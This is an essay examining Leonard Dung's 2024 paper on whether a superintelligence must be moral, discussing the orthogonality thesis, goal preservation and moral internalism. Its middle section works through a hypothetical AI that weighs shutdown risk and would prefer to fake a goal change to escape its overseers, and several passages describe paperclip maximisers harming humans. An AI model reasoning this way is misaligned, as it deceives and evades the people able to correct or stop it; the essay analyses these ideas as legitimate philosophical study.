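# Leonard Dung's "Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?": the argument and the objections to it

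## The question and the claim Dung defends

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, a definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Some philosophers and AI researchers fear that people will build such a mind, that it will pursue morally bad goals, and that humanity will not survive the conflict. This fear assumes that a superintelligence could have bad goals, and the philosopher Leonard Dung examines that assumption in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024).

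The argument that AI threatens human existence depends on the assumption. Michael Cannon, who wrote a paper with Vincent Müller on whether AI poses such a threat, reduces the argument to two premises in the forum post *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk). The first is that artificial superintelligence is possible and would be out of human control. The second is that more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal. The conclusion is that there could be an uncontrollable superintelligence whose goals are at odds with human existence. If a superintelligence must have good goals simply because it is so intelligent, the second premise is false and the argument fails, however powerful the machine is and however little control people have over it.

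There is a case for supposing that a superintelligence would be moral, and Dung makes it himself in a plain-language summary of his paper. Other things being equal, someone smarter should be better at reasoning and learning and should know more, including about morality. Dung borrows an example from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson: very few of the great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. Werner Heisenberg is perhaps the most striking exception, but most outstanding researchers quickly left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler, while large parts of the German population did not. If intelligence helped Einstein see what was wrong with Nazism, it should help a superintelligence see what is wrong with killing everybody.

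This is weak evidence about machines. Many of the émigrés were Jewish and had reasons to leave that had little to do with intelligence. Everyone in the sample is also human. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that human minds form a small, tight cluster in the space of all possible minds. The political theorist Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different to us, but their brains were nearly identical, and they are close neighbours in that wider space. Even if intelligence and decency go together in humans, they might not in other kinds of minds.

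The journal *Analysis* published Dung's paper in 2024 (volume 84, issue 4, pages 730–738). He sets out two objections to the view that intelligence and goals are independent, replies to each, and ends with a tentative argument of his own. The first objection, which he draws from Müller and Cannon and from Peter Railton, is that a superintelligence would also be good at moral reasoning, and so would see that a bad goal is not worth pursuing. The second, from Olle Häggström, is that if there are knowable moral truths and moral judgements necessarily motivate, a superintelligence would know what is right and want to do it. Dung's positive argument starts from reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems by scoring their behaviour. By his own account most of the paper is negative, which limits what it can prove, because refuting two arguments against a thesis does not show that the thesis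 is true.

Other writers have so far engaged little with the paper. Van Belle's *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) cites it twice in passing, once to support the assumption that a sentient superintelligence will hold moral beliefs and act on them. Dung does not argue for that assumption. Lu's *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) and Myers and Everett's *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026) address related questions without citing the paper, and there seems to be no published reply to Dung by name.

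### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

Dung defends Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the view that intelligence and final goals are independent. Bostrom claims that an agent could in principle have more or less any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. He describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", as on a graph with intelligence on one axis and motivation on the other, where each point stands for a possible agent.

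A final goal is something that an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else, as most people want money for what they can buy with it. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something when doing it helps to achieve a goal the agent already has. People file tax returns for instrumental reasons, because filing averts trouble that would get in the way of other things they want. Dung commits himself to very little about what a goal is in general. Roughly, a system's goals are the things that motivate its behaviour or the states it wants to achieve. For present-day AI, he uses a less demanding notion, on which attributing a goal to a system is a way of characterising a pattern in its behaviour, so he does not have to settle whether such systems have anything like human desires.

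Intelligence in this thesis is instrumental. Bostrom uses the word to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", and Dung follows him, taking it to mean the ability to attain arbitrary goals. This definition does not restrict what the goals are.

Bostrom admits that "freely" is a little too strong. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for a very complicated goal. Motives may belong to an agent only if they connect properly with the way it makes decisions, which takes processing power. And a mind that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), defends a narrower version of the thesis, on which superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are physically as well as theoretically possible in our universe. In the formulation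 that Myers and Everett quote, he excludes goals that are too complex to be feasible and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. All of these exceptions are unusual cases, and none of them excludes a goal because it is morally bad.

The stock example is an AI whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. Bostrom introduces it alongside a machine that wants to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and another that wants to calculate the decimals of pi for ever. In the version Dung uses, the superintelligence transforms all matter into paperclips, humans included. Even without malice, it has instrumental reasons to get rid of humans, because their bodies are usable material and they might interfere. Bostrom calls the general pattern "instrumental convergence", in which agents with very different final goals tend to pursue many of the same means, including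 resources, survival and the preservation of their present goals. The example also shows that "bad" goals in this debate include goals that are not wicked in themselves. Wanting only paperclips is a bad goal for a superintelligence because an agent that wants nothing else gives no weight to anybody's life.

Many people would at first call a machine that did this a fool. Bostrom can grant that something is wrong with it, because he distinguishes intelligence from richer senses of rationality. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, in which a man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose great suffering on a coming Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day, even though he minds the suffering as much as anyone would when Tuesday arrives.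 Parfit holds that this is irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on that and needs only the weaker point that the man is not necessarily unintelligent, since he could plan his week around his preference with perfect skill.

Bostrom also argues that the thesis could hold even if there are objective moral facts and anyone who fully grasps them is bound to act on them, because an agent could be flawless at working out means to its ends but lack a faculty needed to fully grasp those facts. He doesn't rely on David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire, though that view would support the thesis. If Hume's view is false, a strong enough standing desire might still outweigh the motivation from moral beliefs, or great intelligence might not bring those beliefs with it. It might also be possible to build a system so alien that it has no clear counterpart to beliefs and desires,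 but that could still be directed at any goal.

Defining intelligence as skill at reaching goals, whatever they are, makes the orthogonality thesis easier to defend, and Müller and Cannon complain that the argument for existential risk relies on a richer notion of intelligence elsewhere. But the definition doesn't make the thesis trivially true, because it could still turn out that no agent can have, or learn, certain problem-solving abilities unless it also has certain final goals. Dung holds that a critic of the thesis would need to show exactly this.

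### Possible goals and likely goals

People tend to confuse three claims: that a superintelligence could have bad goals, that it could have almost any goal, and that it will probably have bad goals if people build one.

To deny that superintelligence is *necessarily* moral, Dung only needs to show that a superintelligence could have bad goals. He argues for this through orthogonality, the claim that more or less any goal can accompany superintelligence. He thinks orthogonality may be the logically stronger claim, and in any case it entails the one he needs. Many conceivable goals are bad, so if orthogonality is true, some bad goals can accompany superintelligence, unless the exceptions allowed by "more or less" include every bad goal. That would be too many exceptions for "more or less any goal" to make sense.

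A superintelligence could have a bad goal even if the orthogonality thesis were false. Suppose its only possible final goals were maximising paperclips and promoting happiness. Orthogonality would be false because all other goals would be ruled out, but the superintelligence could still be a paperclip maximiser. So a critic who finds a counterexample to orthogonality, such as a mind that wants to be stupid, has not yet shown that superintelligence would be safe. The critic would still have to show that the impossible combinations of intelligence and goals include all the dangerous ones.

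Neither of these possibility claims settles how likely bad goals are. Bostrom notes that although orthogonality makes most combinations of intelligence and goal logically possible, giving a superintelligence a particular goal may not be easy in practice. Myers and Everett stress that the thesis does not claim that intelligence and goals are statistically independent. It would still hold if more intelligent AI systems tended, in practice, to fit human morality better.

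Even careful writers forget this point. Shortly after making it, Myers and Everett infer from Armstrong's formulation that knowing how intelligent an AI is should tell us nothing about its goals. That would make intelligence and goals statistically independent, which does not follow from a claim about which agents can exist. Bostrom suggests that it is "probably technically easier" to build a superintelligence that values only the decimals of pi than one that values something like human welfare. He may be right, but this is a guess about engineering, and the orthogonality thesis does not support it.

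Dung mostly separates the claim that a superintelligence could have bad goals from claims about how likely that is. He points out that Railton's position, on which moral abilities by default come along with general intelligence, is strictly compatible with orthogonality. It conflicts only with the spirit of the thesis, because it would make bad goals very unlikely and so still undermine the argument for existential risk. Dung therefore responds to it, and to that extent his paper does address likelihood. In his summary he also predicts that a superintelligence would usually keep goals that are bad for humanity "once it has them", but his defence of orthogonality doesn't estimate how often it would come to have such goals.

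### Between bad goals and catastrophe

Getting from the possibility of bad goals to a disaster requires several further claims, and Dung does not defend them all. He does not argue that people can or will create a superintelligence. He leaves open how hard it is to design very advanced AI with good, or at least harmless, goals. He also leaves open how dangerous bad goals would be, including whether they could lead a superintelligence to cause human extinction. So he concludes only that the risk is significant if superintelligence is probable and if it is very difficult to give it harmless goals, and he calls both of these strong assumptions. In a footnote he adds that an AI might overpower humanity without being a superintelligence, provided it is superior in some strategically important domains. Even a proof that every superintelligence is moral would therefore not show that these less capable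 AIs are safe.

Dung has argued separately that bad goals are dangerous. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that misaligned AGI poses catastrophic risks. By AGI they mean AI that surpasses humans in virtually all cognitive capacities. They reason that power and resources are useful for so many final goals that an AGI able to dominate humanity would have a strong incentive to do so. They present this argument as credible but not established, and think that establishing it would ultimately take extensive empirical evidence.

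Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call an AI misaligned when its goals differ from the ones its designers intended, whether or not its goals are morally bad. A machine that faithfully served a would-be dictator would be aligned, even though its goals would be terrible. They treat misuse of this kind as a catastrophic risk in its own right. The 2024 paper is about moral goals, so a machine would not count as moral just because it reliably does as it is told.

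Dung writes that if a superintelligence necessarily has good goals, "we don't need to worry about harm from it", but he qualifies this in a footnote. If humanity's extinction were morally good, a morally adequate superintelligence might cause it, and he says that in that case we probably ought not to resist. This qualification keeps his argument consistent but makes the guarantee weaker than it first looks. A superintelligence that had to be moral would protect people from being wrongly killed, but whether they survived would depend on what morality requires. Someone who thinks that people may defend their lives even when the world would be better without them will not accept that they ought to give way, though Dung's "probably" allows for that view.

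## Does better moral reasoning bring better goals?

Dung discusses two versions of the objection that a superintelligence would reason its way out of bad goals. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, find a flaw in the logic of the argument for existential risk. The philosopher Peter Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, gives a reason to expect intelligence and moral sensitivity to develop together.

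### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon accept both premises of the risk argument but think "intelligence" means something different in each. The claim that superintelligence would escape human control concerns general intelligence, which is like ours but better and includes the ability to reflect on goals. The orthogonality thesis concerns only instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching given goals. If they are right, the conclusion doesn't follow.

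They try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. They doubt the orthogonality thesis if both premises are about general intelligence. A person brought up to count grains of sand could think it over and give it up, so a far more capable mind should be able to do the same. If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, they doubt that the machine would be dangerous. A chess program has no information about the world beyond the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to realise, for example, that it needs electricity or that it could weaken its opponents by means other than chess. But a machine that can think beyond the game in this way seems to have general intelligence, which is what lets an adult playing a small child decide that the point is to have fun and let the child win.

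Müller and Cannon illustrate this with "AlphaGo+++", an imaginary and hugely improved version of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. People who fear superintelligence suppose that it could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, would realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and might conclude that it should kill all humans to improve its chances. On their view, it apparently could not also realise that it is responsible for its actions, that world domination may involve suffering, that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary. They ask why a system that can work out what is relevant to winning would stop before it realised that it should reflect on its goals.

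The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He distinguishes two senses of "accessible." A thought is weakly accessible to an AI if the AI can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the AI can also conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider anything humans can. But more intelligence can make a false thought less strongly accessible, as a cleverer mind is less likely to conclude that the moon consists of green cheese. And if "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, then the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal, is false.

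This last step defines a moral term by the AI's own goal, which is surely not what Müller and Cannon meant. Häggström anticipates this objection and tries a definition that doesn't depend on the AI, on which killing all humans is bad because it lowers the world's balance of pleasure over suffering. The AI could accept this and carry on, because it cares about Go and not about pleasure. This answer is better, and it makes the line between the two lists less arbitrary. The AI acts on thoughts that help it win. Some of the supposedly inaccessible thoughts would also help, since a machine planning to dominate the world would benefit from knowing that people suffer under domination and resist it.

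### Railton on how minds learn

Railton suspects that intelligence and ethics are not separable, because learning to respond well to evidence and learning to respond well to ethically relevant features of a situation may have a common root. Removing one ability would then seriously damage the other. If engineers instead built a general intelligence first and added ethics afterward, somebody could presumably remove the ethics and leave the intelligence intact.

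Railton starts with infants. A baby cannot check that her eyes and memory are reliable before she relies on them, because any check would use them. She has to trust them at first and adjust that trust later. She has to trust other people at first too, because if she waited for proof that they were trustworthy, she would miss the experiences that could supply it. To predict them, she also has to represent what they want and believe, which may differ from her own desires and beliefs. In their second year, children will try to help a stranger finish a failed task without any promise of reward. Railton counts this readiness to cooperate as a basic faculty of learning, alongside perception and memory, because so much of human intelligence is social in origin. He thinks much of this applies to machines too. Self-driving cars, for example, would learn faster if they shared their driving data than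 if each used its own to gain an advantage over the others.

### Understanding and motivation

Dung replies that both versions confuse what an agent understands with what it wants. The orthogonality thesis could be true even if every superintelligence were superb at ethics and could correctly say what it ought to do. If a superintelligence whose only final goal is to maximise paperclips works out that this is wrong, it still needs a motive to act on that conclusion, and all its motives come from the paperclip goal. Adopting a better goal would normally lead to fewer paperclips, so it has no instrumental reason to adopt one and can carry on while knowing that it is doing wrong. Dung grants that a superintelligence could probably reconsider its goals, but it might not want to.

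Dung's reply rests on the premise that something can motivate a superintelligence only if it contributes to a goal the system already has. He attributes this premise to defenders of the orthogonality thesis and says what follows if it is true. Someone who thinks that recognising a good reason can create a new motive will reject the premise. Häggström ran into this problem when the evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximiser couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal. He answered that if it did, its goal had never really been to maximise paperclips. He later admitted that this is a little circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have such a stable final goal. Dung's example has the same weakness, since describing a superintelligence that wants only paperclips does not prove that there could be one.

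Dung says that the objection misconstrues the orthogonality thesis, which is only partly fair to Müller and Cannon. They do write that the thesis denies "any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals", which is a mistake, because the thesis is about which goals an agent has, not whether it can reflect on them. But they also discuss the gap between insight and motivation. They ask whether an AI could see that it has the wrong goals and still have no motivation to act otherwise, whether a superintelligence could lack motivation, and whether it would then be dangerous. The last two questions are irrelevant, since a paperclip maximiser lacks moral motivation but is motivated to make paperclips. The first is a real question. Müller and Cannon treat moral insight without moral motivation as an extra assumption that needs defending, whereas Dung thinks the thesis already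 allows it. He needs to defend this possibility to show that a superintelligence could have bad goals, and he takes this up in his reply to the objection from moral internalism, the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate.

The reply is weaker against Railton, who defines sensitivity to ethical concerns as a capacity to "detect and respond appropriately to ethically relevant features". An agent that detects suffering and ignores it lacks this capacity. Railton also describes an artificial system that gives other agents' goals "intrinsic weight" when it decides what to do. Such a system cares about those goals for their own sake, so it already has the motivation that Dung says moral understanding does not include. Dung asks why an agent with a fixed goal would change it, which does not answer Railton's question of what goals an agent would acquire while becoming intelligent.

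There are other objections to Railton's argument. Predicting people requires a model of what they want, but a swindler can have one without caring about them. Cooperation helps agents learn, but they can cooperate for instrumental reasons and stop when it no longer benefits them. Railton replies that a manipulator may do well by exploiting a community of inquirers but could not build and sustain a good one. This is plausible for humans, who have different interests and need one another. But a thousand copies of a paperclip maximiser could trust each other completely and share everything they learned, because they would all have the same goal, and none of them would need to care about humans. Railton also suggests that a superintelligence should see that humans are worth more as partners than as "peons or fodder". That gives it an instrumental reason to treat people well, but only while they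 are useful to it.

### When an agent would change its goal

Häggström explains why a superintelligence would be reluctant to change its final goal. A superintelligence whose goal is to make paperclips needs a standard to decide whether preserving ecosystems is a better goal. Its goal is still paperclips while it decides, so it compares the two choices by how many paperclips each will produce.

Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible and can make 100 a year for ten years. At the end of the first year, it can switch to the goal of looking after forests, after which it will make no more paperclips. Switching would mean making 100 paperclips instead of 1,000, so it keeps its goal even if it is convinced that forests matter more.

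Now suppose that people can read its goals and don't like what they see. If it still wants paperclips at the end of the first year, there is a 95% chance that they will shut it down. If it has switched, they will let it run, and its forestry work will yield 30 clips a year as a by-product. The expected numbers of clips are:

- Keeping the goal: 100 + (0.05 × 900) = 145
- Switching: 100 + (9 × 30) = 370

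Now the AI would serve its current goal better by switching to the new one. With these numbers, that is true whenever the chance of shutdown is above 70%. The AI's reason for switching isn't moral, since if the people in charge preferred stamp collecting to forestry, and stamp collecting yielded as many clips, it would adopt that goal instead. It would also rather fake the switch, because a successful fake would let it go on to make 1,000 clips. So it has reason to really change its goal only if people can tell a real change from a fake one.

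Bostrom lists four kinds of situation in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals:

- Others can see its goals, so it gains by having goals they trust. It might make keeping its promises a final goal in order to make deals.
- Others have preferences about its goals, which it wants to satisfy or frustrate.
- It has a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate.
- Part of its goal takes up more storage or processing than it is worth.

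The invented AI changes its goal because of other people's preferences. Häggström has a more dramatic case, in which a more powerful AI captures a paperclip maximiser, reads its source code and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. The captor will destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it comes across if the maximiser refuses, but will maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it obeys, so the maximiser obeys. Häggström adds that the example seems to fail for an agent that follows functional decision theory, a controversial theory of rational choice designed partly to help agents resist blackmail.

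In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that changes an AI made to its goals for such reasons would probably depend on how intelligent it was, and that many kinds of AI might come to have partly similar goals. This would connect intelligence to goals, but not necessarily to good ones, because the AI would be adapting to whoever had power over it. A superintelligence beyond human control would have little to fear from people. Dung mentions these exceptions in a footnote, and they barely weaken his argument.

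### Humans do revise their goals

Humans often think about their final goals and change them, so Dung needs to explain why a superintelligence would be different. He gives two answers. The first is that human final goals may be basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen. People don't revise their goal to eat or breathe, so in this respect they would be like the paperclip maximiser. The second is that humans and AI systems are very different. Dung thinks the final goals of many current AI systems come from processes independent of their intelligence and reasoning, which may not be true of humans.

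The comparison with eating and breathing is not very convincing. Breathing is largely automatic, so we learn little from it about what reflection can do. Eating is a fairer test, and people do sometimes overrule hunger, as when a hunger striker is willing to die for a political cause. The cause can't just be a means to food or air if the striker will starve to death for it. So people have final goals besides biological drives of this kind, and those other goals are the ones they seem to revise. Some people even alter the drive itself by taking appetite suppressants to lose weight. Dung could reply that another goal supplies the motive in each case, as his premise requires. He would be right, but he would no longer be relying on the claim that people leave their basic drives alone.

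Bostrom's example of people willingly changing their final goals is the decision to have a child. Someone who makes it may expect to come to value the child for its own sake, even without liking children in general. He suggests that this may serve a final goal the person already has, such as becoming someone who cares about another person. Häggström thinks humans are flexible because they are confused about what their final goals are, or whether they have any, so they try out different ones until something suits them. He thinks a superintelligence would know what it wanted, and the closest human comparison he can think of is a heroin addict who robs his old mother to pay for the next shot.

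A superintelligence might not have a single clear goal, though. If it wanted to make paperclips and also wanted its goals to be morally defensible, it would have a reason to listen to arguments against making paperclips. If it had the vague goal of making people's lives go well, it would have to work out what a good life is, and moral reasoning would help. In these cases, better moral understanding could change what it does without any new source of motivation. But an AI could have several goals, or vague ones, without moral reasoning being relevant to any of them. If it wanted both paperclips and staples, it could decide how many of each to make without giving any weight to human life. If a single-minded paperclip maximiser is possible, that is still enough for Dung's main claim, but it doesn't answer Railton's argument, which is about what is likely.

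### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it fails to take the necessary means to a goal it has. But an agent can do everything a goal requires until it abandons that goal, and neglecting the goal after that isn't instrumentally irrational because the agent no longer has it. They conclude that abandoning a goal never makes an agent instrumentally irrational. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and they don't predict that AI systems will abandon theirs.

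A critic adapted one of Southan and colleagues' examples to argue against their view. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose this goal and never finish. She doesn't press it. According to Southan and colleagues, she does nothing irrational on either day, because on the first she has the goal and paints, and on the second she no longer has the goal. The critic says she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and needs to press the button to get one.

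Southan and colleagues answer this kind of objection by arguing that, although it is normally irrational to deprive yourself of means you will need, there is an exception when what you give up is the goal itself, because by the time you fail, you no longer have the goal. The critic replies that Marian's mistake is rejecting a necessary means, which she does before she fails at anything.

The critic seems to be right about Marian, because she wants the wall to be blue. Some goals, though, depend on the desire lasting. A person may want to go to a concert on Friday only if they still feel like it then, and they lose nothing if the wish fades. But a paperclip maximiser's goal is for there to be paperclips, whatever its goals may be later.

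Formal models of self-modifying agents support this distinction. They represent an agent's goals as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent values it. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proved that an agent will not choose to modify its utility function if it judges changes by the one it has now. In his model the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement, so it also stays as it is when the options are equally good. Everitt, Filan, Daswani and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, compared agents that evaluate the future in different ways. An agent that foresees the effects of a change and judges them by its current utility function will resist changes that make things worse by that standard. A "hedonistic" agent, which judges future outcomes by whatever utility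 function it will have at the time, will modify itself, because it can adopt a goal that is trivial to satisfy. In their models a change of goal affects the world only through the agent's later actions. Nobody else can read the goal and react to it, so these results are compatible with Bostrom's exceptions.

These proofs do not refute Southan and colleagues, who ask what rationality requires of anyone with a goal, including agents that don't fit the models. But Dung can accept their conclusion. To argue that a superintelligence could keep a bad goal, he needs to show only that intelligence alone doesn't give it a decisive reason to abandon the goal, not that abandoning it would be irrational. If keeping and abandoning a goal are both rational, a superintelligence that keeps wanting paperclips is making no mistake.

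Dung's prediction that a superintelligence would usually keep its bad goals needs more support than this, but it doesn't depend on rationality requiring an agent to keep its goals. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow uses decision theory to argue that instrumental rationality creates a bias towards preserving one's desires, even if those desires are chosen at random. Such a bias would support Dung's prediction while allowing for exceptions. If Southan and colleagues are right that reason permits an agent to drop its goals, their conclusion is no more reassuring, because a superintelligence that cared about people could also stop caring about them without being instrumentally irrational.

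## Would knowing what is right make a superintelligence do it?

Dung's reply to Müller, Cannon and Railton assumes that a superintelligence could understand that it was doing wrong and have no motive to stop. Some philosophers deny that any mind can be like this, because they think that judging an act to be wrong already involves some motivation not to do it. If they are right, and there is an objective morality to discover, a machine clever enough to discover it might become good as a result. Dung takes this argument from Häggström's *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018). In steps, it goes like this:

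1. There are objective moral truths, which do not depend on what anyone thinks. This is moral realism.
2. It is possible to know these truths. Moral sceptics deny this.
3. A superintelligence would know them.
4. Necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something is motivated to do it. This is strong moral internalism.
5. So a superintelligence would necessarily be motivated to act morally.

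Dung treats step 3 as following from steps 1 and 2. Strictly, it doesn't, because some minds may be able to know a truth that others can't. For example, a mind without a sense of taste may never know what coffee is like.

Häggström raises the argument without endorsing it. He considers moral realism as one of four challenges to the theory of AI goals that Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro developed, and calls the criticisms "far from conclusive". In his 2021 reply to Müller and Cannon, he calls the combination of realism, knowable moral truths and internalism the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and says he is sceptical of it. The internalism he describes there is also stronger than step 4, because knowing the true morality compels a sufficiently intelligent agent to act on it, whereas step 4 guarantees only that the agent has some motivation to do so.

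Because Häggström can't rule the Tall Order out, he concludes that it lowers the risk from AI without removing it. If someone thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20% if the Tall Order is false and zero if it is true, giving it a 10% chance of being true lowers their overall estimate from 20% to 18%. But catastrophe is possible even if the Tall Order is true. If pleasure is all that matters morally, a superintelligence would have strong moral reasons to turn all the matter it could reach, including human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Häggström takes this case from Bostrom, who suggests keeping the Milky Way for humans and converting everything else. However, a machine that had to follow the true morality could agree to this only if morality allowed it.

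### Weaker links between judgement and motivation

Suppose a woman concludes that she ought to give a tenth of her income to charity. According to strong internalists, she must feel at least some motivation to give, or she has not really reached that conclusion. Externalists think she could sincerely reach it and be completely unmoved. If she is moved, they think something else about her explains it, such as a wish to be a good person. Conditional internalists think the judgement must motivate her only if she meets some further condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. On their view, someone too depressed to be moved by anything may still believe that they ought to help a friend.

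If only conditional internalism is true, the argument fails unless a superintelligence has to meet the condition. A paperclip maximiser is not psychologically normal. It might be practically rational, depending on what the term means. If it means responding properly to moral reasons, nobody has shown that a superintelligence must be practically rational. If it means only skill at finding means to ends, a superintelligence has plenty of it, but the orthogonality thesis denies that this skill brings moral motivation.

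The argument also fails if other motives can outweigh the moral one, as many internalists accept. Dung mentions both problems, then sets them aside and assumes strong internalism to make his task harder. But strong internalism, as he defines it, does not solve the second problem. Lu defines internalism as a necessary link between a sincere moral judgement and "at least a minimal motivation". A machine with a slight reluctance to kill and an enormous desire for paperclips has that minimal motivation but would still kill. So Dung concedes too much when he says that strong internalism seems to give a valid argument that a superintelligence is necessarily moral.

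A defender could add that moral motives always override other motives. In a passage quoted in the online reading-group post *Superintelligence 9*, the blogger John Danaher expects a staunch realist to say that true moral beliefs would probably overwhelm a machine's other goals. This would repair the argument, but it is hard to believe about people, since most of us have at some point sincerely thought that we ought to do something and then not done it. The defender would have to say that we never really thought so, or explain why a superintelligence would have a stronger will.

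Dung notes that the main premises are reasonably popular. He cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers, in which 65.35% of metaethicists (who study the nature of morality and moral judgement) accept or lean towards moral realism and 25.88% towards anti-realism. They are more evenly split on internalism, with 41.18% accepting or leaning towards it and 44.80% towards externalism.

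The argument requires both realism and internalism, and these figures don't show how many people hold both. If the same people answered both questions, the overlap is between about 6.5% (65.35 + 41.18 − 100) and about 41%, the figure if every internalist is a realist. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both (0.6535 × 0.4118). Dung thinks it is clear that being a realist makes someone more likely to be an externalist, so the real figure is probably below 27%. This makes sense, because if moral facts are like other facts about the world, it is odd that just learning one would motivate anybody. Some of the internalists presumably accept only the conditional version, so even fewer people accept everything the argument needs.

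### Dung's reply: what counts as a moral judgement

Dung's main reply is that even strong internalism would not make a superintelligence moral. He takes internalism to be a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about how moral reasoning will affect a mind. Bachelors are necessarily unmarried, but a bachelor can still get married, after which he is no longer a bachelor. Similarly, if moral judgements necessarily motivate, a machine without moral motivation is not making moral judgements, whatever sentences it produces.

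Philosophers usually discuss this using the amoralist, an imaginary person who reasons well about morality but doesn't care about it. An example is a professor of ethics who writes excellent papers and gives her friends wise moral advice, but has no motivation to do what she says she ought to do. Externalists offer her as a counterexample to internalism. Strong internalists usually accept that someone could write the papers and give the advice without caring, but they deny that she sincerely judges that she ought to do what she says she should.

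They explain this in different ways. R. M. Hare suggested that such a person uses "ought" in an "inverted commas" sense. A teenager who says "I ought to write Grandma a thank-you letter" may mean only that the family expects it, and an amoralist who says that killing is wrong may mean only that other people call it "wrong". On Danielle Bromwich's account, amoralists are not genuinely competent with moral terms. They are roughly like someone blind from birth who uses a light meter to name colours correctly. We might doubt that this person fully grasps what "red" means.

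Dung considers a superintelligence that says "killing is wrong" and then, without hesitation, turns all humans into paperclips. Strong internalism allows this scenario. It implies only that the machine's statement was not a sincere moral judgement, which, as Dung says, "is not comforting".

This reply works because step 4 supports two valid inferences. The defender of the argument infers from a machine's moral judgement that it is motivated, while Dung infers from a machine's lack of moral motivation that it has made no moral judgement. We therefore can't tell from internalism alone which kind of machine we will get. The same is true if the link between judgement and motivation is part of the nature of the mental state and not just of our concept of moral judgement, as Lu's definition allows. To reach the hopeful conclusion, the defender needs a separate reason to think that a superintelligence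 must make real moral judgements.

### Can a superintelligence lack moral knowledge?

Step 3 seems to provide that reason, since ethics is surely one of the domains in which a superintelligence greatly exceeds humans. Knowing that killing is wrong involves judging that it is wrong. If the paperclip maximiser makes no real moral judgements, it has no moral knowledge. In that case, any ordinary decent person knows something important that it doesn't, so perhaps it is not a superintelligence.

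Nobody seems to have raised this rejoinder against Dung in print, but it does show how his two replies can seem to conflict. In his first reply, the paperclip maximiser can be superb at ethics and know that it is doing wrong. If strong internalism is true, it can't know this, because it has no motivation to stop. The replies are consistent if they cover different possibilities, in both of which the machine kills people. If externalism is true, it may know that killing is wrong and not care, whereas if strong internalism is true, it doesn't care and therefore doesn't know, at least not in the full sense.

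Dung responds to the rejoinder by arguing that the machine's failure to make moral judgements has nothing to do with how intelligent it is. On all the internalist accounts he considers, the amoralist's statements don't count as moral judgements because they lack the right motivational role. Suppose two machines give the same correct answer to every ethical question, notice the same inconsistencies in moral theories and are equally good at foreseeing the consequences of actions, but only the first is motivated by its conclusions. According to a strong internalist, only the first has moral knowledge. But superintelligence is defined by cognitive performance, and the two machines perform equally well, so it is hard to see why the second would fail to meet the definition.

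I think this mostly answers the rejoinder.

It assumes that the second machine is possible, and Railton might doubt that anything could become so good at ethics without coming to care about it. But that doubt rests on a claim about how minds learn, which internalism doesn't support.

Defining superintelligence to require moral knowledge would mean that every superintelligence makes moral judgements, but it wouldn't make anyone safer. A machine without that knowledge could be just as good at physics, persuasion and military strategy, and just as dangerous.

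Such a machine would be like Bostrom's agent that lacks the faculty for grasping moral facts. The forum post *The domain of orthogonality* argues that lacking this faculty would rule out more goals than Bostrom suggests. People would try to stop a machine from turning them into paperclips, so the machine would need to predict their behaviour. If that behaviour depends on objective moral truths, the machine would have to learn those truths to predict it well. If the truths also motivate whoever grasps them, the machine would then stop wanting to harm anyone. The post admits exceptions, since implicit knowledge of morality might not motivate, and a machine might be powerful enough to ignore how people react.

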